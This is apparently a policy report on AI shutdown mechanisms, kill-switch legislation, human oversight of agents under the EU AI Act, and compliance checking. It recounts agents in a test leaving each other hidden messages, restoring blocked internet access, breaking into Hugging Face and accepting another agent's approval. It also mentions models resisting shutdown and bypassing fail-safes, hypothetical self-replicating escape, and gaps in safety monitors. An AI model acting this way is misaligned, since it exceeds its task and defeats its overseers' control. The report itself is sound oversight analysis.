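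Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would normally need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which looks possible because Republicans sponsored or co-sponsored all three bills on stopping models. Trump is the bigger obstacle. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), and he prefers that the industry police itself (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

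## Can an advanced AI system be shut down on command?

A developer can shut down an AI model on command if every copy runs on servers the developer controls. Shutdown gets harder when other companies run the model, and nobody can guarantee it once copies are on machines whose owners are unknown or won't help. A powerful system runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

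### A model on its developer's own servers

A developer that hosts its own model can end inference, which means that its servers stop running the model. It can also revoke the keys that identify customers' software, which cuts off the customers but leaves the model available to the developer's staff. As a last resort, it can cut the power or the network connection to the building, though that stops everything else there too. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a shutdown on this scale "could be trivially easy".

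A company that has prepared should be able to stop running a model within minutes, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Shutting down one model does not stop the developer's other models or anything the model has already started, such as a program on a customer's computer.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer than the shutdown itself. After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedures to shorten this delay. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, a rule that Knight Capital's staff did not have.

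OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this claim after it knew what to look for. Monitoring can also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

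### A model that several cloud companies run

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and also licenses it to three cloud companies, which run copies in their own data centres for their customers. The developer can stop the copies on its own servers, but it has to ask each cloud company to stop the others unless it has kept technical control over them.

The shutdown is complete only when the slowest company has finished. The developer might need ten minutes, and two of the cloud companies might need an hour each. The third might wait until morning because its night engineer can't tell whether the request is genuine. The engineer has good reason to be careful, since a forged request would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor. The companies can avoid most of this delay by agreeing beforehand who may give the order and how to verify it.

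The AI Kill Switch Act would partly cover this case. A large cloud company could meet the revenue threshold in the US House draft, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order it directly to stop its copies of the model. But a cloud company that earned only $300 million from the model would fall below the threshold and could keep running it.

The draft also leaves unclear whether a developer would have to be able to stop licensed copies of its model. It requires each company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". This could mean the model the developer created, wherever it runs, or only the copies the developer itself operates. Under the first reading, developers would have to write shutdown terms into their cloud contracts.

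### Public and stolen weights

A developer that recalls open weights can't track the recall the way a manufacturer can by offering refunds and counting returned products, because the developer doesn't know how many copies exist and someone who deletes one copy may keep another.

The developer can still delete the files from its own site, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove them, and ask companies that host the model to stop offering it. This could cut off many users within a day or two, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own, so their users often rely on a hosting company. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights and has enough hardware can keep using them, even offline. Cancelling the licence would achieve little, since many open licences are irrevocable and a criminal would ignore a cancellation.

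Under the EU AI Act, a recall only has to aim to disable a system or return it to its provider. A provider ordered to recall an open model could therefore presumably comply by taking all the steps above, even if thousands of copies survived.

The Kill Switch Act might not bind the developer of an open model. A developer that publishes weights for download but runs no service of its own probably doesn't "operate" the model in the bill's sense, and may not earn enough from it to be covered. The duty would fall on any large company that hosted the model for paying customers. This is sensible, because the hosting company can switch the model off and the developer can't. But the duty wouldn't cover anyone who runs the model privately.

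Models run from stolen weights are harder to shut down, because the thief will not list the weights on a public platform and the developer may not know about the theft. If investigators trace the copy to a rented server, the cloud company can close the account within minutes. But if the thief runs the model on their own hardware in a country that refuses to cooperate, there may be no way to stop it except sabotage or force.

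### A system on machines its operators don't control

An AI agent can break into other organisations' computers while its model still runs on the developer's servers, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The developer can stop such an agent from deciding anything further by shutting down the model. But it can't remove the programs and accounts the agent left on other organisations' machines. These remain until the owners find them, and the developer may not know who all the owners are.

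A system that has copied its own weights to other machines is the hardest to shut down, because stopping it on the original machines would not stop the copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after such an escape when the system still depends on computers that people can identify. If nobody acts during that period, the system may spread enough copies to survive the loss of any one of them.

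Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it. A contained system can do no more damage for now, but dormant copies might survive on ordinary people's devices and restart once the authorities restored the network. Officials would have to remove these copies before lifting the emergency measures, or leave some measures in place indefinitely.

Gruetzemacher's scenarios are hypothetical. A system that escaped would need to find enough hardware to run on, which is difficult for the largest models but easier for smaller ones. Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

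### Why stopping a model may not stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. The harness stores the agent's instructions and memory, sends questions to the model and carries out the answers, for instance by running a command or sending an email. In USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor whom an understudy can replace. If OpenAI cut off his agent, he could switch it to Anthropic, then another American company, then a Chinese model.

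For example, a shop might use an agent to pay refunds. The agent's harness runs on the shop's server and normally calls one developer's model, with a second company's model as a backup. The agent starts refunding people who never bought anything, and the first developer cuts off its access to the model. The harness gets an error message and sends the same task to the second model a moment later. If the fault was in the agent's instructions or memory, the refunds continue. To stop the agent, the shop has to stop the harness or revoke its access to the payment system.

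In ITPro, Gary Barlet of Illumio advises organisations not to depend on a single AI provider, so that a shutdown doesn't halt their work. Backup models are usually good practice for this reason, but they can also keep a faulty agent running after its developer has cut it off, so organisations need a way to stop the agent itself.

MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that is meant to shut down AI agents on command. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product should work well for systems that check the agent's credentials with it each time, but it presumably can't stop the agent from using a password for another service that the agent has found or created.

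Most businesses know which server their agent runs on and can turn it off. Nguyen says the only guaranteed kill switch would be to shut down the whole internet, because a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can exist anywhere online. This is true once a harness has spread to unknown machines.

Tests have found that some models interfere with instructions to shut down, and researchers disagree over why. Some suspect an early form of self-preservation, which could become more dangerous as models improve. Others think that training rewarded these models for finishing tasks, or that the models received conflicting instructions and prioritized the wrong one. Operators can build a reliable stop without settling this question if the stop works from outside the model, for example by cutting power or revoking credentials. A stop is much less reliable if it requires the agent to obey or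 if the agent has permission to change it. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes until someone stopped it manually.

### Stopping an AI everywhere at once

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

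| Measure | What it would take | Why it might fail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct internet traffic | Control of nearly all the main backbone providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Networks may reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI may find other routes | Finance, public safety and infrastructure lose connections |
| Shut down the domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations behind its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies work for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses directly | Most websites become unreachable for ordinary users |
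| Disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites and private links remain | Some regions could lose contact entirely |
| Set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics | About 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land | Buildings shield computers, and the AI may have backups | Damage to power grids, and possible nuclear retaliation |
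| Release software that hunts the AI or competes with it for computers | Tools that nobody has yet developed | It may lose to a sophisticated AI | The software could itself get out of control |

Vermeer concludes that these measures are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention and planning more important. The domain name option looks the most practical because most of the organisations are American and the others are in allied countries. But people need domain names more than software does, so it might disrupt the public more than the AI. Shutting down the internet would leave the AI in place, and the people trying to remove it would have to coordinate offline.

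Vermeer left local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, out of this assessment, but notes that they would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. To use them, officials need to know where an AI is running, which may be harder than switching it off.

Gruetzemacher sorts the options by the damage they would do. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next would shut down several computing clusters or parts of the network. The most severe would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, and billions of people would probably be affected by the loss of medical care, food and water. A government would need to be almost certain of the threat before doing this, and it may not be certain in time.

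He also wants different plans for accidents and for hostile systems. For example, thousands of AI agents trading electricity with each other could drive up demand faster than people can react. An automatic circuit breaker could disconnect them, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall quickly and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave a safe range. If the breaker failed, the agents should stay disconnected. An AI that was resisting would adapt to a fixed rule like this, so people would have to decide on stronger measures step by step and maintain each one until they had verified that it worked.

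This distinction is useful for legislators because they can require circuit breakers now at fairly low cost. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down national infrastructure, where one false alarm could be disastrous.

### Controls in the chips

Some researchers propose building a shutdown mechanism into the specialised chips that run AI models. A 2024 proposal described on Slashdot would require each chip to have a digitally signed licence, renewed periodically by a regulator and administered by the chip's producer. If the licence expired or was not genuine, the chip would stop working or slow down. Axios describes a similar idea from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

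A large advantage of chip licences over other methods is that nobody has to find the machine. A thief running a stolen model on licensed chips would lose the use of them when the next renewal failed to arrive. But licensing would not affect chips already in use without the feature, or chips from any country that refused to take part. Unless a chip could detect which model it was running, revoking its licence would also stop any lawful work on it. According to Axios, the think tank itself says today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

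The most serious objection is that attackers would target the control itself. The Slashdot report mentions the risk that cybercriminals could exploit it. Someone who stole the signing keys or blocked renewals might switch off hospitals' and banks' computers from another continent. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares kill switches to an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994, researchers found a serious flaw in the chip.

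CyberScoop concedes that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Its objection is much stronger against controls in chips than against the Kill Switch Act, although it applies the objection equally to both. A developer can already switch off its own servers, so an attacker who took over its administrators' accounts could do the same with or without a new law. The act would require the developer to prepare for a shutdown, and it gives officials no direct access. A chip licence would add a new remote control to equipment that other people own, and one stolen key might affect all of it.

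### Is a shutdown mandate worth having?

Critics of the Kill Switch Act think it would fail in the emergencies that inspired it. A Washington Examiner article by self-described lawyers and technologists describes a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked staff out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The article argues for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. This scenario would defeat a kill switch that staff operate by logging in to those servers, but not one that cuts the building's power. It is therefore a better argument for specifying how the switch has to work than for not requiring one.

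The bill covers the most expensive models, which companies run mainly on their own servers or those of cloud partners. The objection that AI is on too many devices for anyone to find is true of AI in general, but it mostly doesn't apply to these models. The critics are right, however, that a duty on the developer achieves almost nothing for copies outside those servers.

Vermeer argued in USA Today that cutting off a data centre also stops all the other work there, so the company risks angry customers and lawsuits. A company that isn't liable for failing to act might never find it rational to use the switch. He also doubts that government staff are better placed than the operator to act quickly and with enough certainty. These points suggest making operators liable for harm that a timely shutdown would have prevented, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't do.

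A shutdown can harm the businesses that depend on a model, and ITPro reports that small companies are the most exposed because they are likely to rely on the same few frontier models. Supporters of a kill switch can respond that the possibility of a shutdown gives companies a reason to list the processes that use AI and prepare a fallback for the important ones. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch wouldn't address every risk but would set an emergency baseline for frontier developers.

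Few organisations seem prepared to shut down an AI system on command. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security software and benefits from alarming figures, but even half that share would mean that many organisations had no tested way to stop their agents.

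Governments also need to practice for AI emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Officials must know whose model to stop before an emergency order can work.

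The case for a mandate therefore depends on whether it makes companies rehearse shutdowns. As drafted, the Kill Switch Act requires them to "maintain a technical capability" but does not explicitly require them to test it. A company could keep a shutdown procedure without ever trying it or examining how it would affect customers. Annual drills would answer much of the criticism that the duty is empty, at least for models on known servers.

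### Which wording can engineers deliver?

The most precise terms in the Kill Switch Act are "stop inference" and "terminate user access", which a company can do on its own servers and an inspector can check. The same list ends with "shut down such technology", which adds little if it means those servers and is impossible to comply with if it means every copy of a published or stolen model. SB 1047's final text avoided this problem by limiting full shutdown to models that the developer "controlled", although it should have defined that word. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop that ends in a safe state. Engineers can provide this for one system with a known use, such as a CV tool, but not yet for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

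A workable law would require each company to be able to stop the systems it runs and to have agreed procedures for stopping the copies it licenses. For example, once a developer decides or is ordered to shut down a model, the law could give it 15 minutes to end inference on its own servers and an hour on its cloud partners' servers. It could require companies that operate agents to stop the harness and revoke its credentials within the same time. Companies would have to show in a yearly drill that they can meet these limits.

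If an AI system spreads to machines outside its operator's control, the law can require the operator to report the spread immediately, preserve records and help the machines' owners remove the system. The operator can do all of this but can't guarantee that no copy will survive. If legislators want it to remain possible to shut a model down, they have to set conditions before its developer publishes the weights, as SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have done.

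## How do oversight rules apply to AI agents?

The EU AI Act has no separate oversight rules for AI agents. Its human oversight requirements, in Article 14, apply to an agent only if it is a high-risk system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that a person stands between an AI system and its effects on the world. A loan officer can read a score before acting on it, but an agent can act before anyone reviews its decision.

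### What changes when software takes the steps

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for about a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. Someone checking one sale at a time might have approved each of them, because the mistake lay in the overall pattern, which an agent's overseer may not see until the accounts arrive.

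Some of an agent's actions are also hard to undo. When The Wall Street Journal tried a later version, the agent gave away a PlayStation 5. The newspaper could only ask for the console back, because it couldn't override the gift the way a recruiter can correct a score.

Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't solve this. Suppose an office's agents carry out 50 tasks a day, with 200 steps in each. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 approvals would take about 28 hours of staff time a day. Nearly all would be for harmless steps such as opening a file, so staff would soon click "approve" without reading. This approval fatigue is a likely result of asking people to look for rare errors. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". If the agents asked for approval only before the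 three riskiest steps in each task, staff could spend two minutes on each request and finish in five hours.

One task may also involve several companies' models and tools. The company that builds an agent must help overseers understand it, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough for this. Model developers, for their part, can't foresee every combination of tools that their customers will connect.

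### A recruitment agent under Article 14

Suppose a software company sells the supermarket chain an agent instead of a CV-scoring tool. The agent reads 3,000 CVs, ranks the applicants, invites 200 to interviews and emails rejections to the other 2,800.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat an agent made up of several components as one system. If the components together influence a decision about a person, the whole system is high-risk when its combined purpose is on the Annex III list. The draft extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". It exempts a recruitment tool that only acknowledges applications or schedules interviews, because neither task affects who gets the job. An email module that sends rejections carries out the selection, so a company couldn't avoid Article 14 by describing the module as a separate product.

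The software company is the provider, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The developer of the underlying language model is neither.

Outside tools make these roles less clear. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its components. If an agent finds and uses an online background-check service during a task, it adds a supplier with which the provider has no agreement. The provider can avoid this by restricting the agent to a fixed list of tools. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility.

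Article 14 requires that overseers can override or reverse an output, but it doesn't specify the step at which they must be able to intervene. A recruiter can do this properly only before rejections go out, because rejected candidates may then accept other jobs. The provider should therefore make the agent hold rejections for, say, two working days while recruiters check the ranking. The agent can send invitations immediately, since a mistaken one leads only to an unnecessary hour-long interview.

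Under Baum and Laux's test, recruiters who can stop the emails during those two days count as a switch. Article 14 probably requires no more than that, but the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would still protect applicants whose CVs nobody read.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the chain wouldn't have to use the two-day hold, because deployers have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. But instructions that only recommend reviewing rejections "where appropriate" would require little of the chain.

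### What does "stop" mean after the emails have gone?

Suppose the agent sends one rejection email a second, with no hold before sending. After ten minutes, a recruiter notices that it has rejected everyone with a foreign qualification, and she presses "stop". By then it has sent 600 emails and has 2,200 left.

Halting the model may not stop those 2,200 messages, because they could already be queued at the email service. The stop also has to clear the queue, withdraw the agent's access to the email account and halt any other agents it started. To reach a safe state, the system should then mark all 2,800 applicants as undecided and give the recruiter a list of the 600 who need a correction.

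Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks suit agents, because a kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The first objection applies only to automatic stops, since a person who notices in time can stop an agent for a reason nobody foresaw. The second is correct, but Article 14 requires only that the system halt in a safe state, not that it undo what it has done. The software company could therefore comply even though 600 people had received wrongful rejections.

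Slowing the agent down would help more than a better button. At one email every 30 seconds, only 20 rejections would have gone out in those ten minutes, and the whole batch would still finish within a day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight which only reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, so people must also set constraints beforehand and inspect the results afterwards. Setting those constraints could then be the deployer's duty under Article 26, while Article 14 would oblige the provider to build an agent that can follow them. This reading assumes that reacting alone isn't "effective" oversight, a premise no court has yet considered.

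### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran without the full safeguards that protect customers, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

- In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store, and later that month they reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May.
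- On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the store. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the store, and testing resumed.
- By 8 July, agents had restored their message board and internet access.
- On 11 July, agents that were looking for answers to their test broke into Hugging Face, and over the next two days they gained wider access.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
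- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff began to stop the test runs. They made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI therefore noticed the break-in about eight days after it happened, and more than seven weeks after the first sighting of unusual behaviour. Hugging Face contained the attack first. In its initial disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

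Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early warnings and the alert on 19 July.

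In one exchange, an agent paused because it had concluded in its written reasoning that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A rule that agents must wait for approval therefore needs software that verifies the approval came from an authorised person.

### Would the law have reached it?

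The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it excludes structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties. However, the government could argue that a covered system was involved, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, though less extensively than the research model. Congress could settle the testing question by specifying that the exclusion no longer applies once a system enters someone else's computers without permission.

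Even then, the bill would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, within the 15-day reporting deadline, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, so an emergency order would have come too late. OpenAI could have stopped its test runs, but its staff didn't realise they needed to, so a duty to monitor internal runs would have been more useful. The FRONTIER Act would cover training and internal use, but from what has been disclosed, this incident fell well short of its threshold of an imminent catastrophic risk.

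Providers must meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements by the time they put a system on the market or into service, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before then. Article 14 would therefore not have covered OpenAI's research model even if the high-risk rules had already applied. Testing a model's hacking ability also isn't on the Annex III list of high-risk uses.

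The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, requires signatories to assess loss of control as one of four named systemic risks. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code contains no specific measures for controlling agents, such as emergency stops.

The exemption for testing makes sense for a CV-screening tool, which can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, but much less sense for an agent that can break out of the test. Applying all of Article 14 to every laboratory experiment would be excessive, but lawmakers could require developers to monitor tests of models with advanced hacking abilities, name someone who can stop a test, and report any escape.

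OpenAI has since adopted some of this voluntarily. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it is clarifying who may stop a run or approve a restart. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That would take the decision away from people, but it seems sensible for a test run because a needless stop does little harm and agents can act faster than staff.

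### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for agents and limit each agent's autonomy, tools and data in advance. It also recommends that people remain accountable and approve actions at significant checkpoints, and that organisations test and monitor their agents and train the people who use them. The framework addresses approval fatigue more directly than Article 14 does, because it advises organisations to choose which actions need human approval.

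In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agents in January 2026. Identity management was one of its six priority areas, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that under the act, NIST would write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions fall within accepted uses. Tracking would help a company that doesn't know which agents its staff have installed, but OpenAI knew in July that it was running the agents and still had not noticed what they were doing.

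### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Proposed remedies for agents include requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, identifying agents, and limiting their spending and access. None has been thoroughly tested as a legal requirement, and the evidence differs for each.

| Remedy | What it could do for the recruitment agent | What the July incident suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-stakes actions only | Make a recruiter release the rejections | The early steps looked harmless, and an agent accepted another agent's approval |
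| Agent identification | Show applicants and other companies whose agent contacted them | Agents used other people's credentials |
| Spending and access limits | Slow the emails and restrict the agent to approved tools | Agents got around access limits; limits on effort per task might have helped |

Requiring human approval only for high-stakes actions is the best answer to approval fatigue, and research on reviewers supports giving people fewer cases and more time. But it is hard to decide which actions are high-stakes. The message board began when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and no sensible rule would have required a person to approve that note. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that Article 14 requires the level of oversight to depend on each action, and that no existing software for enforcing rules on running agents adjusts oversight in this way.

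Identification has the weakest evidence. It should help when a well-behaved agent causes a problem, since the recipient of a strange email could contact the agent's operator. But an agent that breaks into systems with stolen or exposed logins appears under someone else's name. Identifiers built into OpenAI's own network might have helped its staff trace the activity sooner, though that is a guess.

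Limits don't depend on anyone paying attention, and Knight Capital's losses show what can happen without them. A budget would have capped the vending machine's losses. Limits on access are less reliable for agents that can hack. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws and regained internet access within days of the first repair.

A limit on computing might have worked better. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Capping the effort per task and instructing agents to give up on impossible ones could have ended many of those runs early. OpenAI also found that its customer-facing software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. That result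 is promising, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, and models may find ways around these safeguards too.

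## How is compliance checked and enforced?

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system usually checks its own compliance before the first sale, and a national authority may check it later. EU product law has long worked this way for goods such as toys and machinery.

### From self-assessment to a fine

From December 2027, the company that sells the CV-screening tool will need a conformity assessment before it puts a new version on the market. For hiring tools, as for most uses on the Annex III list, the company carries out this assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and checks the tool's technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems. The documentation must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, so the company at least has to write down how a recruiter could notice and correct a bad score.

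The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the hiring tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years but has to submit it only if an authority asks. The CE marking therefore means only that the company itself has declared that the tool complies.

Independent assessors, called notified bodies, examine some other systems. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the outside assessment that product law already requires. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Until those exist, these providers need an outside assessor.

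After an AI system is sold, market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and logs, test it and, if that isn't enough, ask for its source code. Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), said in October that member states were still setting up their authorities.

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties, including those on human oversight, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. Giving an authority misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million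 or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office that neglects oversight may face no fine.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 101.

### The unfinished standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could settle much of what Article 14 leaves vague. According to the European Commission, once the Official Journal cites a standard, authorities have to show that a provider following it does not comply. Most providers will therefore probably build what the standard describes.

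The standard is very late. The Commission requested it and others from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The Official Journal has since cited a first AI Act standard, EN 18286 (described in Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), but it covers a provider's quality management system, not what overseers can do.

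The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The standards bodies have narrowed it to logging and moved oversight to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. Both were still drafts in early December 2026. CEN sent the logging part out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. If the oversight part is also published a year after going out for comment, it will appear about four months before the hiring rules apply, and the Commission will still have to review it.

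Judging by its contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems to address several gaps in Article 14. The draft has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, on cases where nobody could intervene in time, and on the independence of the people who review biometric matches. Another clause limits the risk that a provider may leave for deployers to handle. Depending on its wording, the clause on testing for automation bias could require an experiment or merely a record that the provider considered the problem.

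To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group finish the six most delayed drafts. If the comments on a draft are favourable, they will skip the final vote and deal with remaining criticisms in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). The oversight standard could therefore carry the presumption of conformity for years despite a known weakness. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the fast track could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

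Providers can use interim guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight, and ISO/IEC's international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was in draft. Neither gives a provider the presumption of conformity.

### Checklists and experiments

Assessors can test human oversight with a checklist, an experiment or both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two methods. A checklist turns Article 14 into items to tick, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. Checklists are quick, and auditors already use them to check documentation.

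A team of recruiters could pass every item on the checklist and never correct a score. The physicians in the Pakistani trial would have passed the item on training, yet planted errors still misled them. A longer checklist would not fix this. Langer and colleagues point out that the list could keep growing, with items for the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs they detect and how many they correctly override. Langer and colleagues consider this much better evidence, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or in studying how people use software. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has established whether to repeat the test after every update or change of staff.

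The cost of a test depends largely on how realistic it is. Suppose the provider of the CV tool wants to measure what share of wrong scores recruiters correct, to within ten percentage points. If the true share is about 60%, the test needs roughly 92 wrong scores.

| Wrong scores in the test | CVs to read | Recruiters' time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 920 | 46 hours |
| One in 50, closer to real use | 4,600 | 230 hours |

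At €40 an hour, the realistic version costs about €9,200 in recruiters' time, plus the researchers' fees. A real study would need somewhat more CVs, because one careless recruiter may miss many errors. A vendor with several large customers can afford this. Comparing designs is more expensive. To tell a screen that helps recruiters catch 70% of errors from one that helps them catch 60%, the provider would need about 350 wrong scores, or about 875 hours of reading, for each screen.

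The lack of a benchmark is a bigger problem than the cost. If the recruiters correct 60% of wrong scores, no law or published standard determines whether that is enough. For fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to compare their decisions with, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

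One suggestion is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This condition seems wrong, because a checklist can give clear results even when recruiters approve everything the system recommends. It would be better to require experiments for the systems that could do the most harm, starting with the modest requirement that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

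### A document, a demonstration and a drill

Likewise, a written shutdown procedure is evidence that somebody has thought about who may stop the model and how, but not that the procedure works or that the engineers on duty have read it.

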